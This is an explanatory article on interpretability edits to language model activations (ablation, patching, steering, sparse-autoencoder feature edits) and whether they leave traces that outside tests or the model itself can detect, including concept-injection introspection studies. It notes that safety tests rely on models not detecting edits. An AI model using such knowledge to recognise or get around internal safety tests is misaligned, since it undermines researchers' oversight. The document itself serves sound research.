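# Do activation edits leave traces that a language model can detect?

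## Activation edits and the traces they can leave

An activation edit changes a language model's internal numbers, called activations, while the model runs. Interpretability researchers use these edits to test which parts of the computation cause an output. They delete one part, or replace it with a part from another run, and see how the output changes. Safety researchers also use the edits to bring out or suppress a behaviour during a test. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) points out that researchers often assume, though few say so, that the model cannot detect the edits.

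Whether the assumption holds depends on what traces an edit leaves. An edit may produce a state that the model would not reach by itself, and the rest of the computation may respond to the difference.

### The forward pass and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In one forward pass, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write more than one token, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

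Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the pass in a way that many later researchers have taken over. The model starts with a vector for each token, the embedding. A stack of blocks follows. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. A final step turns the last vector at a position into scores for the next token. Along the way every layer computes its output from the running vectors and adds that output back to them. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers:

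hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (output of layer l+1)

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, each residual stream activation has 5,376 numbers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

The additive design makes edits easy, because adding a vector from outside has the same form as what every layer does. It also lets edits persist, since information that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note. A vector inserted halfway up the model therefore becomes part of the input to every layer above, and attention can carry its effects to later positions in the text.

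### Four kinds of edit

In what follows, x is the prompt, h(x) is the activation that the model computes on it, and the arrow means "replace with".

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output a(x) with a value c that carries no information about the input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define this requirement as statistical independence from x, so c may be a constant or a random draw. Two common choices are zero and the component's average output, and the choice affects the result. If the model does worse on a task after the ablation, researchers conclude that the component was contributing to that task.

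Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run: h(x) ← h(x′). For example, *PatchLens* (2026) uses a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third pass runs the target prompt with the source run's activation at one layer and position. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activation there was enough to carry the difference. Researchers can also patch only part of the vector, down to a single direction.

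Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activation h(x): h(x) ← h(x) + αv. The steering vector is usually a difference of averages. For a concept such as "ocean", *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes the activation at the last token of a prompt asking the model to talk about the concept and subtracts the mean activation over 100 unrelated nouns. In concept injection, researchers steer the model with such a vector and then ask whether it notices anything.

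Feature edits need a second, separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It approximates an activation as h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, a constant vector b plus a sum of a few learned directions called features, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. Setting feature j to a new value g gives h(x) ← h(x) + (g − fⱼ)dⱼ, which is steering along dⱼ by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. The amounts can be large. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

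### Off-distribution and out of context

The natural distribution, p(h), is the distribution of activations that the unedited model produces over ordinary inputs. A state is off-distribution when it is improbable under p(h). Adding a steering vector at ten times its normal length may produce such a state, and so may zeroing an output that is never normally near zero.

The patched Eiffel Tower state, by contrast, is a vector the model does produce, on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. It is out of context, meaning that it is natural for some input but not for the one the model is reading. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping tokens between matched prompts for a related reason. The swapped prompt is ordinary text and gives in-distribution activations, whereas Gaussian noise on the embeddings pushes the model's internals off distribution.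 This reasoning applies to the run that supplies the vector. Once pasted into the other run, the vector sits among activations that still encode the Colosseum. Li and Janson call what can follow "spoofing". The inserted value may lead the model to treat its input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the untouched components carry. Because training never covered that combination, an edit that is only out of context at one layer can make later activations incoherent and push them off distribution.

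An activation h is out of context if it is improbable under p(h | prompt). Taken literally, this definition is too strict to be useful, because the weights and the prompt fix every activation. p(h | prompt) therefore puts all its probability on one vector, and any edit, however small, counts as out of context. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. They prove that different prompts give different states with probability one, under mild assumptions about how training starts and proceeds. Anyone who has the weights and the text can rerun the model and subtract the original activations from the edited ones to find the edit, apart from small rounding differences. In practice, then, detection depends on whether a reader can work out what the state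 should have been. Most readers know less than the full prompt and weights. They may know the topic or the neighbouring activations, and for them an edit is out of context to the degree that it is improbable given what they know.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt reproduces a steered state. The intuition is that there are only countably many prompts, so the reachable states are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift away from one point will practically never land exactly on another. But the same argument covers a shift a billionth of the usual length, so a state that no prompt can reach may still be probable under p(h). The paper leaves open how close steered states come to natural ones.

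Experiments by Mishra and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. They used an inversion algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, which tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the resulting activation matches the observed one. On three small models, of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, the algorithm recovered the prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token on every steered run. When Mishra and colleagues accepted the nearest token at each position rather than requiring a match, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strength. The steered activations were far from those produced by any candidate token, but the closest was usually the original. In principle, someone with the weights and the steered activations but not the prompt could therefore recover the prompt, rerun it without steering, and subtract the two sets of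 activations to find the edit.

### Why length is a poor measure of naturalness

Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, so a shift of fixed length can be trivial or extreme. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With μ for the mean of the natural activations and Σ for their covariance matrix (which records how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together),

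d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, their standard deviations are 10 and 1. An edit that moves an activation a distance of 3 from the mean along the first coordinate shifts it by √(9/100) = 0.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. An edit of the same length along the second shifts it by √(9/1) = 3 standard deviations, which a normally distributed variable exceeds in about one case in 370.

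Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) base a test on this formula in *In-Distribution Steering*. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour, reduce their dimensions, and count a steered state as in-distribution if its distance is below the 95th percentile of the natural distances. About 5% of the natural states used to set the threshold therefore fail the test too.

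Mahalanobis distance tracks p(h) only if the distribution of activations has the right shape. *Genesis Steering* (2026) explicitly assumes an elliptical distribution, in which points at equal distance have equal density. Real activations may not fit this assumption. If natural states form two separate clusters, the midpoint between them has a distance near zero, even though the model may never produce a state there.

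Edits are also harder to detect when activations have many dimensions. If activations with 5,376 coordinates were Gaussian, the standardized squared distance of an ordinary state from the mean would average 5,376, with a standard deviation of about 104. A shift of three standard deviations along one coordinate adds only 9 on average. A general test based on this distance would miss the shift, but a matched filter, which tests for that one direction, could detect it. Compressing the activations to fewer dimensions helps if it preserves the direction of the edit.

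### Three readers of a trace

A signature is a measurable difference between edited and unedited runs that could be used to infer the edit. A reader is anything that uses the signature. The three distinct readers are an outside statistical test, the model's later layers, and the model's own answer when someone asks it.

Edits are easiest to detect with the outside test, because the person running it can store thousands of natural activations and may also have the weights. But the test can flag a state as highly unusual even when the edit has no effect on the later layers. Suppose a layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W. If the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit doesn't change the result. Grant and colleagues treat this as a case of harmless divergence.

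A signature in the later layers doesn't guarantee that the model will report it. The layers may pass the difference on as a change of topic or tone without linking it to the question "did anything happen?". Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured seven models before any training for the task, and the best reported 8.1% of injected concepts. They also cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which intermediate layers held a detection signal that the final layers suppressed. The wording of the question also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the steering before the model answers, and finds information about the injected concept in the responses and intermediate states only under some prompts.

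An outside test's failure to detect an edit also doesn't show that the model can't detect it. The later layers have access to the whole text through attention, so they could detect a state that is ordinary under p(h) but wrong for this conversation. A general outside test would miss such a state.

### Detection rates and false positives

A true positive is an edited run in which the reader reports an edit, and a false positive is an unedited run in which it reports one. Both rates are needed to judge detection, since a reader that always answers "yes" has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

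*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that Jack Lindsey's concept-injection experiments on Anthropic's production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. This is good evidence that the false-positive rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 100 trials with no false positives, the true rate could still be about 3%, and lowering the bound to 0.3% would take 1,000 such trials.

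A false-positive rate of 3% can make most reports wrong when edits are rare. Suppose a model reports an edit in 20% of edited runs and 3% of unedited runs. If half the runs are edited, about 87% of its reports are correct, but if only one run in a hundred is edited, about 6% are. The bound also applies only to trials like those in the sample, so a hundred repeats of one prompt support a claim only about that prompt.

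### Changing a state to test a self-report

Much of the interest in these traces comes from experiments that test whether a model has a self-model, meaning a representation of its own states that it uses to answer questions about them. An accurate answer is weak evidence of a self-model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase. In a stronger test, the researcher changes an internal state, keeps the visible text the same, and checks whether the self-report changes to match. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists this causal dependence as one of four criteria for introspection. The others are accuracy, a causal path that stays inside the model, and a report that draws on a representation of the state rather than translating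 the state directly into words.

The weakness of this method is that the edit changes more than the state being studied. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for an edit that produces an accurate-looking report without involving that state. The bypass can be as crude as a general push towards "yes". In the paper's test on small models, across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection pushed the model towards "yes" just as much on a factual question whose correct answer was "no" as on the question about its own state.

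Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accuracy cannot separate "someone edited my activations" from "my current state is unusual" when an experiment contains only normal and steered trials. Both statements are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, and models that had done well on the simpler test often reported injections on these trials too. They also point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector passed a threshold could detect interventions reliably without monitoring anything.

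The same worry applies to questions that never mention editing. Suppose a researcher weakens a direction that seems to encode certainty, asks the model how sure it is, and gets a lower number. The model may have based its answer on its own certainty, as the researcher hopes. But the edit may also have directly made words like "unsure" more likely, or the later layers may have responded to a disturbed state with a hesitant answer, as they might after any similar disturbance. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher needs at least a control edit that is equally unnatural but leaves certainty unchanged.

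## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation compared

An ablation needs a replacement value because the later layers cannot run without some vector in the component's place. The choice of value affects both how natural the edited state is and how much the edit harms the model's predictions. These two effects are separate, and the experiments mostly measure the harm.

### What goes in place of the output

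The component's output on prompt x is a(x) = c + v(x), where c is its average output over a reference set of prompts and v(x) is the part that varies with the prompt. X′ is a prompt drawn at random from the same set, independently of x.

| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Effect on c and v(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | removes both |
| Mean | E[a(X′)] = c | keeps c, removes v(x) |
| Resample | a(X′) = c + v(X′) | keeps c, swaps v(x) for v(X′) |
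| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²) | keeps both, adds random error |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that harms predictions least | removes v(x), may change c |

Li and Janson call Gaussian noise a partial ablation because the result still depends on x. The other four methods in the table are total ablations, since their replacements carry no information about x. Researchers often add the noise to the token embeddings instead, so the component computes its output from a noisy input.

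Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. Let M(X) be the model's prediction on a prompt X, and M(X, a) its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a. Then

a* = argminₐ E[ D( M(X) ‖ M(X, a) ) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. No total ablation can do less harm than a* on the same prompts. A random replacement amounts to trying many constants and averaging their losses, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest entry. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which gives an approximation.

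Whether a method keeps c can decide what an experiment finds. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly because its weights were compiled rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries token positions. These are the same for every input, so they belong to c. Zero ablation removes them and the model fails, while resampling replaces them with identical values and leaves the output unchanged.

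Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding important connections in this model. The methods used resampling, but the researchers scored them against a list of the connections that matter under zero ablation, so the methods appeared to miss some. One method already ablated connections, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two, which had ablated whole components, to do the same. All three then perfectly matched the list of connections that matter under resampling.

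### Two components with different outputs

Suppose a component outputs a single number that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is ten standard deviations below the average, far outside anything the component produces. The mean, 10, is the most likely value, and a resampled value falls between 8 and 12 about 95% of the time.

Gaussian noise does worse than either. In causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts, researchers commonly use noise with three times the natural standard deviation. Adding such noise to this component raises the standard deviation of its output to √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2, so about a third of outputs lie more than three natural standard deviations from 10. The original value still accounts for a tenth of the variance, so the noise makes the output unnatural without fully removing the information.

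Now suppose that the component outputs a value near +3 on half the prompts and near −3 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each peak. The mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation are the same edit, and both insert a value six standard deviations from the nearest peak. A Mahalanobis test would still score 0 as perfectly central, because it measures distance from the mean. Of the methods in the table, only resampling is certain to insert a value that the component could produce.

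Such components exist. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the outputs of individual attention neurons (single coordinates of what the attention heads compute) in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words. Most neurons had outputs distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so their means were close to zero. A minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. They therefore propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with its most common value. In the example above, that value would be roughly +3 or −3.

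The mean also becomes less typical as the number of dimensions grows. If a head's output has 64 independent Gaussian coordinates, the standardized squared distance of an ordinary output from the mean averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. The mean has a distance of zero, more than five standard deviations below average. A test that flags only large distances would miss it, so the test needs to flag unusually small ones too.

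### A natural value that clashes with its surroundings

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, say resampling is probably the most principled choice, because the model actually produced every inserted value. But like the patched Eiffel Tower state, an inserted value may not fit the activations around it.

Suppose the outputs of two components, A and B, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. On the current prompt, both equal 2. A researcher resamples A and draws −1, an ordinary value for A alone. But when B is 2, A has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of only 0.31, so −1 is more than nine standard deviations below that mean. Resampling A raises the pair's Mahalanobis distance from 2.0 to 9.5.

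Mean ablation also breaks the correlation, but less severely. In this Gaussian example, the squared distance of the pair averages 2 in unedited runs, about 10 when A is fixed at its mean, and about 21 when A is resampled. Resampling is therefore the more natural edit if only A is considered, but mean ablation is more natural if both values are considered together, and the later layers receive both.

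A researcher could avoid the clash by drawing A from the values that are plausible given B. Statisticians do this when they ablate the inputs of a model, such as the pixels of an image. Li and Janson point out that it fails for internal components. A neuron's value can often be recovered almost exactly from other neurons in the same layer, so a draw that agreed with them would nearly restore the original value and ablate almost nothing. A replacement can't both remove all information about the prompt and fit the other components, which still reflect the prompt. Li and Janson conclude that nearly any edit to an internal component takes the full set of activations off distribution.

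Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement activation from a matched prompt that differs only in the details under study. For "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the matched prompt is the same sentence with different names. The inserted value is then consistent with the surrounding activations in almost everything except the names. But the ablation doesn't remove information that the two prompts share, and someone has to devise suitable pairs for each task.

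Resampling gives the most natural value for the component considered alone. The mean usually comes second, unless it falls in a gap between peaks of the component's output distribution, and zero is acceptable only where the component often outputs something close to zero. Noise gets worse as its variance grows. Optimal ablation has no fixed rank because a* is defined only in terms of the model's predictions and may lie anywhere. In context, however, a value from a matched counterfactual usually fits best, and one resampled from an unrelated prompt can fit worse than the mean.

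### How much harm each method does

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. They ablated each of 156 components (attention heads and multilayer perceptrons) in turn and measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) |
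|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

Resampling did almost as much harm as zero ablation, even though every value it inserted was natural for the component. The optimal constant did far less harm, although it also contains no information about the prompt. For the median component, more than four fifths of the loss from resampling therefore came from the inserted value and its effects (the "spoofing" described earlier) rather than from missing information.

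The split is not exact, because gradient descent adjusts the constant a* to suit one task, and a* might therefore do more than remove information. Li and Janson acknowledge that it could bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms.

Pochinkov and colleagues ablated far more at once, working through randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, in three language models and one image model. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of its attention neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51% under peak ablation, 50% under mean ablation and 48% under zero ablation. Under resampling it fell to between 18% and 27%.

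This is weak evidence against resampling in general, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Activations that are normal for gibberish are badly out of context in ordinary prose. The ranking also varied between models. In the image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

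Li and Janson's work on causal tracing provides the most informative comparison for Gaussian noise. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the token embeddings of the subject in a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restore the original output of a few layers at a time to measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% before corruption. Noise lowered it to 12.3%, and replacing the embeddings with an optimized constant lowered it to 8.7%.

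The constant also showed more clearly where the model recalls the fact. Restoring five attention layers around layer 32 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability when the constant had hidden the subject, but the best result with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to contribute little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise thus reduced the apparent difference between important and unimportant layers. This fits the warning in Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that noise can push the model's internals off distribution, although the information that noise leaves behind may also contribute.

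Miller and colleagues studied what the choice of ablation does to claims about circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still works. For the task with the two names, they compare the model's scores for the right and wrong name:

faithfulness = 100 × (score gap with the rest ablated) / (score gap in the full model)

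The researchers who first described the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small used mean ablation and reported 87%. When Miller and colleagues resampled whole components instead, the figure was significantly lower. Ablating connections rather than components raised it. In one variant the median was well above 100%, which would mean the circuit separates the names better than the full model does. Other variants gave figures below 0%, which means the circuit favours the wrong name. The figure also varied widely between prompts under any one method, so an average close to 100% can hide many prompts on which the circuit does not match the model.

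More recent work found that the choice between zero and mean ablation mattered less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined five models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They ablated the circuit for one task, using zeros or means, and measured the loss of accuracy on the same task or another. Across 180 combinations of model and tasks, the losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit.

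The main conclusion held under both zero and mean ablation. Ablating a circuit of large components hurt other tasks about as much as its own, whereas ablating a circuit of neurons mostly hurt its own task. The size of the second effect differed between the two methods. With one way of finding the circuits, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating another task's neurons did, by 29 percentage points under zero ablation and 36 under mean ablation.

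These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' findings. A high correlation means the same ablations do the most harm under both methods, even if the amounts differ. Li and Subramani also removed many components at once and counted only right and wrong answers, so small differences in predicted probabilities would not show up. Their check supports using either method for broad comparisons between circuits, but it does not show that zeros and means produce equally natural states.

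### Why harm does not measure unnaturalness

In these language model experiments, mean ablation usually did less harm than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found the opposite in image networks, where fixing a unit at its mean activation hurt performance more than fixing it at zero. They therefore used zero in all their ablation experiments.

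The likely reason is the shape of the distribution. These networks used rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the other 10%. Its mean is 0.5, a value it never produces. Zero is its normal output when the feature is absent, while 0.5 would indicate a faint trace of the feature in every image. If the units that Morcos and colleagues ablated were like this, zero was the more natural value as well as the less harmful one. Their result shows that the mean is not always less harmful, but it does not by itself separate harm from unnaturalness.

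The component with outputs near +3 and −3 does separate them. Suppose the later layers turn +3 into a 99% probability for answer A and −3 into a 99% probability for answer B, with a smooth logistic curve that passes through 50% at zero. Fixing the output at 0, which is also the optimal constant by symmetry, gives each answer a 50% probability and causes a KL divergence of about 0.64 on every prompt. Resampling causes none when the new value has the right sign and about 4.5 when it has the wrong one, for an average of about 2.25. Zero ablation therefore does less than a third as much harm as resampling, even though the component never outputs 0 and regularly outputs the resampled values.

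Harm to the model's predictions is also a poor guide to how easily an outside test can find the edit, because the edit leaves a trace whether or not the predictions suffer. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all fix the component's output at a constant, so recording it on two different prompts gives exactly the same vector, which would not normally happen with an unedited component that responds to its input. A resampled component's output varies as usual, so testing that output alone would reveal nothing odd, but comparing it with the outputs of neighbouring components would show that their usual correlation had vanished.

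### Self-repair in later layers

Ablation can also do less harm than expected because later layers compensate for the ablated component. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect.

They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let all later layers react. They used resample ablation, which replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts.

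One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation and added up the changes:

change in score ≈ −(direct effect of the ablated layer) + (compensation by later layers)

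The compensation had two sources. In the examples shown, a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the top answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. Many of the late multilayer perceptrons lower the top answer's score in an unedited run, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The compensation was therefore highly predictable there, but it was incomplete at every layer past layer 13.

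The name "self-repair" suggests that the model notices damage and responds to it, but the redundancy may have been there anyway. In the simplest form of redundancy, two layers always write the same answer, so one copy remains when the researcher removes the other. This cannot fully explain self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues saw the remaining layer's contribution grow, and simple duplication would leave it unchanged.

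But a later layer can grow in importance without detecting an edit, because it can apply the same rule as always to a different input. For example, a layer might raise the score of the best answer to a target of 4. If earlier layers supply 3, it adds 1, and if an ablation cuts their supply to 0, it adds 4. It would also add 4 on an unedited prompt where the earlier layers supplied nothing. The multilayer perceptrons may also follow a fixed rule. If they always subtract 70% of the score that the attention layers supply, then removing 2.0 from the supply reduces the subtraction by 1.4, and the net loss is 0.6.

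Researchers who had earlier seen backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout also compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way. They leave open what the compensating heads respond to.

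A direct test would use unedited prompts on which the layer happens to contribute as little as it does after an ablation. If later layers contribute as much on those prompts as they do after an ablation, the compensation is part of the model's ordinary processing. If they contribute more only after an edit, they are sensitive to the edit itself. McGrath and colleagues do not report this comparison, and state-dependent redundancy explains their results without assuming that the model detects the edit.

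Under either explanation, the later layers behave differently in edited and unedited runs, so their outputs carry a trace of the ablation. This trace can be large even when the model's final answer hardly changes, because the later layers' compensation keeps the answer stable. A small effect on the final answer is therefore poor evidence that an ablation left the rest of the computation unchanged.

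### Whether a model can report an ablation

These ablation experiments measured the names, facts, numbers or image labels that the model predicted, and none included a question about whether anything had happened to it. Li and Subramani included instruction-tuned models, which can answer a direct question, but scored them only on the six tasks. The results therefore give no evidence about whether a model can report an ablation or a resampled patch.

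Unlike concept injection, zero, mean and optimal ablation insert no concept for the model to identify, so the model could at most detect that something was missing or wrong. A resampled patch carries content from another prompt, which the model might in principle also name. The experiment would need to control for damage to the components that the model needs to answer the question, since such damage would make a "no" uninformative. If later layers compensate for most of the loss, little of the difference may remain by the time the model answers.

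## Patching one direction or subspace of a state

Researchers patch a single direction when they think that it carries a particular piece of information, such as which of two names came first. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

h(x) ← h(x) + [vᵀh(x′) − vᵀh(x)] v

The edited state has the source run's value along v and its original values along every direction at right angles to v. Both parts come from ordinary runs, but their combination may be unnatural, for the same reason that a resampled component can be inconsistent with its neighbours.

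Researchers rarely know v in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The method rotates the activation with a matrix Q, swaps some of the rotated coordinates for those of the source run, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts Q, with the model's weights frozen, to make the edited run give the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The share of edits that produce this answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) explains that researchers then treat a low training loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. But the loss depends only on the answer, so nothing in the training keeps the edited state natural.

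### Natural parts, unnatural whole

Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r around the class mean, with coordinates measured from that mean. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the disc's edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the mean. Learning a rotation first does not help, because rotating a disc about its center does not change it.

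Grant and colleagues prove more generally that if every such mixture of natural states is natural, the natural states must include every combination of the values that their coordinates take. Any combination can be built by finding a natural state with the right value for each coordinate and patching these values in one at a time. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property.

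The proof shows that patching can produce states outside the natural set, but not that it usually does. If states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random mixtures land outside it. If the coordinates are independent, the mixtures have exactly the natural distribution. Finding out how far real edits move states from the natural set therefore requires measurement.

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of edit:

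- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They tested it in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 100 contexts and four token positions per layer.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural activations.
- For DAS, they took 1,000 edited states from an earlier experiment that used a variant called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap.

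One of their measures is the straight-line (L2) distance from each edited state to the nearest natural one. This can miss a change in the overall distribution. Suppose half the natural states are at 0 and half at 10, while all the edited states are at 0. Every edited state is at distance zero from a natural one, even though no edited states are at 10. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) detects this change because it measures the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. Here it is 5, because half the points must move by 10. Grant and colleagues subtracted a baseline EMD between natural states so that ordinary sampling variation would not count as divergence.

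All three methods produced divergence, including with edits that reliably produced the intended answer. The size of the divergence is not a basis for ranking the methods, because the experiments used different layers and tasks, and EMD grows with the scale of the activations. EMD also compares whole populations of states, so a large EMD does not show how reliably an outside tester could identify a single edited state.

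### Harmless and pernicious changes

An edit v with Wv = 0, the harmless case described earlier, lies in the null-space of the next layer. Grant and colleagues extend this to a behavioural null-space, which contains all changes that leave a function's output the same.

A patch can also be harmless when it combines values that do not normally occur together. Suppose a variable b is usually +1 when another variable a is low and +3 when a is high, and a later layer uses only the sign of b. Patching b from a low-a prompt into a high-a prompt gives a high a with b = +1. This pair is unnatural, but b is still positive, so the layer's output is the same.

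Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active under the edit and influences behaviour. The model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. In their slides, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that does X with finding "the" pathway that does X. A hidden pathway supports the first claim, because it can produce the behaviour, but undermines the second if that claim is about how the model normally works. Even a null-space change can matter. Adding (1, 1) to the input of a unit with weights (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged but changes both terms, which would mislead anyone studying them separately.

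### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues illustrate pernicious divergence with a network small enough to compute by hand. An activation with four coordinates feeds three rectified linear units (ReLUs):

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns class A if s = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The class means are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean-difference edit adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class B state.

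| State | h | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | s | Context value above which the output is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.25 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.25 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1.25 |

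The edit changes the decision to A in both cases, but only case 1 uses a hidden pathway. In case 1, the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero on all four natural states. In case 2, u₃ stays at zero and the score comes from u₁, which also fires on the first natural A state. Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-distribution circuit, which is true of case 1 but not of case 2.

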